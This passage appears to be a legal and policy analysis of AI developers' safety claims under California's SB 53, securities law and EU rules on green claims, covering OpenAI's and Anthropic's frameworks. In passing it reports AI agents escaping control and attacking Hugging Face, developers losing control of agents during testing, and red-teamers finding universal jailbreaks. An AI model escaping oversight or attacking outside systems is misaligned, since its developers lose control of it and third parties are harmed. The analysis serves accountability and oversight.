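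The argument turns on a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For High capability in cybersecurity, the table includes:

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks |
| Associated risk | More attacks and, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that gets past OpenAI's own controls |
| Safeguards | Security controls, protections against misuse for external release, and protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use |

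Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI held that protections against misalignment are needed only if a model has both this autonomy and High cyber capability. On this reading, the last column lists remedies for the risks in the middle column, and a company doesn't need a remedy for a risk that hasn't arisen. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify it.

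Critics replied that the safeguards column contains no such condition. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

A second table in the framework seems to support the critics. In its row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any of the main risk areas. But this requirement is in a column headed "Potential response", so OpenAI could argue that it applies only to a model that already has long-range autonomy.

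The critics' reading of the safeguards column is more natural, though OpenAI's is a reasonable account of what the safeguards were for. OpenAI's case is weaker on the evidence. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". That performance doesn't show that the model could run a serious attack alone, and the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage attacks.

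OpenAI also used opposite burdens of proof for cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but for autonomy it treated the absence of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had applied its cybersecurity rule to autonomy, it would probably have had to require them even under its own reading of the framework.

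SB 53 raises two legal questions here, whether OpenAI followed its framework and whether the phrase "activating the associated safeguards" was misleading. The good-faith exception applies only to the second. OpenAI could point out that it admitted in the same document that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. According to Gallagher, that admission is on page 29, so people who read only the introduction would probably have thought that every required safeguard was in place.

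OpenAI also disclosed weaknesses in its protections against misuse. In 1,375 hours of testing one component, red-teamers found six universal jailbreaks, or one every 229 hours, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about 10 hours. These disclosures don't in themselves break SB 53's ban, which covers false or misleading statements, not weak safeguards.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented the same protections against misalignment.

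### One framework for the law and another for everything else

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but the developer chooses which document serves as that framework. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework written to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The older policy remained voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on risk reports and external review, but Anthropic could break a promise in that policy without violating the framework that California can enforce.

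OpenAI has since made a similar choice. On May 28, 2026, it published the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) and named it as the company's framework under the California law. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. The new framework has a cybersecurity tier with almost the same definition as "High", but doesn't require any particular safeguard at that tier. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that reduce risks to acceptable levels. A critic who relied on the new framework would have to argue about what "appropriate" means, whereas The Midas Project could quote a specific requirement against OpenAI in February.

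A developer has a fair argument for keeping its voluntary safety policy separate from the one a regulator can enforce. If every ambitious promise became legally binding, a careful company would face more legal risk than one that promised nothing. A voluntary policy lets a company try stricter rules and revise them when they work badly. But readers of a launch post that mentions a safety policy are unlikely to know which of the developer's policies is enforceable.

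The law can still apply to the voluntary documents in some cases. If Anthropic falsely stated that it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, that could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and consumer law might apply too. The two-document approach mainly protects a company that breaks a voluntary promise and is honest about it. Anthropic could also drop a promise openly, as it did in February 2026 when it removed its core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

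### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, basing its case partly on OpenAI's safety statements. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The office alleges that "these statements were misleading" because OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and had told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

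The assurances described there are all process claims. OpenAI may argue that words like "robust" are puffery, and it could cite its February admission that it checked internal Codex activity only after the fact. But a court can ask for logs showing which agents OpenAI monitored and when someone saw the alerts. Those records may be hard to get, since the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

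The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's statements, because a company can endanger the public without deceiving anyone. The unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices generally, so the state isn't limited to challenging statements about catastrophic risk. Penalties under that law can also be far larger than under SB 53. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the unfair competition and false advertising laws, for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The courts counted more than 240,000 violations and set the penalty at $1,250 for each.

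### Anthropic's filing to go public

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Statements in such a filing carry more legal risk than statements in a launch post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the version of the filing in force when the sale begins makes a materially false statement or omits a material fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

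The law can also apply to opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a filing can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion, though the opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The court gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a company that told investors its model was safe enough could mislead them if it had hardly tested the model.

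This liability encourages companies to warn investors about risks, because it is harder to sue a company over a risk it disclosed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing's risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

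In June, Anthropic had described Fable 5 as "safe for general use". The two statements are compatible, since the June one concerns a single product with its safeguards and the other concerns what the technology could do. But the June statement was written for customers, who might not buy a product that sounds dangerous, and the other for investors, who might sue if nobody warned them.

Readers have disagreed about how candid the filing is. Mills called its warnings some of the most extreme in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both could be right if the warnings are extreme by Wall Street's standards but mild by Anthropic's own. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*,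 objects that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, and suggests a second prospectus for the public.

A warning that something "could" happen is neither a process claim nor an outcome claim. Like the disclaimers on many open-weight model cards, it may be true of every product in the industry. It becomes more informative when a company has to distinguish possible harms from past ones. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred. An AI developer that had lost control of a model could therefore face legal trouble if it warned investors only that such a loss of control could happen.

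### Could "safe" follow the rules for "green"?

European Union Directive 2024/825, which has applied since September 27, 2026, deals with vague claims more directly. It bans generic environmental claims to consumers, such as "eco-friendly" or "green", unless the seller can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. Qualifying for the EU's official ecolabel is one way to do so. A seller can also use a general term if it explains the term clearly and prominently in the same place. "Climate-friendly packaging" is therefore generic, but "100% of the energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" is not.

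A complete equivalent for "safe" wouldn't work yet, because AI has no counterpart to the ecolabel. Regulators can set limits on the chemicals in a detergent and test a sample. An AI model's safety depends on the tasks people give it and the safeguards around it, and the developer can change both after launch. If regulators created a safety label now, they would probably have to base it on the tests developers already use, including tests that models can recognise as tests.

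The rule about specifying a claim would be easier to apply to AI. A developer that called a model "safe" would have to state alongside the claim what the model was safe against, how the developer had measured this, and what failure rate it had accepted. Anthropic partly did this for Fable 5 by saying it aimed to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly. Google's statement that Deep Think was "safe to launch" would have needed much more explanation.

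Two other rules in the directive could help. A seller can't make a claim about a whole product if it is true of only one aspect, which would discourage a developer from calling a model safer based on one test. A promise about future environmental performance needs a detailed public plan that an independent expert regularly checks, a requirement that few promises in AI safety frameworks would meet.

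A ban on vague words would still allow specific claims that provide little evidence about safety. "We spent 5,000 hours red-teaming this model" would satisfy a rule against generic claims, even if the testers had broken the safeguards every day. A good rule would also require a developer that advertises a test to publish the test's main result.

### Does liability make companies vaguer?

If courts excuse puffery but hold companies liable for specific false claims, companies have a reason to be vague. The research on climate commitments found that many were vague but couldn't isolate liability as the cause. A rough test for this effect in AI is whether the documents that carry the most legal risk are also the vaguest.

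| Document | Main legal risk | How specific it tends to be |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Advertising and consumer law | Often vague about safety, including before SB 53 |
| System card | SB 53, as well as consumer law | The most test results |
| Framework for legal compliance | SB 53 | Few firm promises |
| Voluntary framework | Mostly for false statements about it | More detailed promises |

The frameworks are consistent with the worry that legal enforcement discourages firm commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI both put fewer firm commitments in the document California can enforce, and xAI dropped its numerical limit on lying from its legally required framework within six months of the law taking effect.

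OpenAI's system card for Astra and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon contain many results that could turn out to be wrong, even though SB 53 has applied to system cards since January 2026. Google's launch post for Gemini 3 had no numerical safety results in November 2025, before the law applied. The system cards probably include these results because SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, though it lets them decide how much to promise.

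SB 53's penalty is also too small to be a likely explanation for most vague wording. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a figure is materially misleading, and a 20% chance that the state would prove it if so, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $20,000. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. With the same probabilities and a settlement the size of Massey's, the expected cost would be $5.3 million, which is enough for lawyers to care about but still small compared with the sales from a major launch.

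Competition is at least as plausible a reason for weaker promises. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, saying the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its firm rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force a costly slowdown. He didn't believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But when a measurement triggers a specific promise, the developer can be under pressure to get a favorable result, so regulators who require firm thresholds also need someone other than the developer to check the results.
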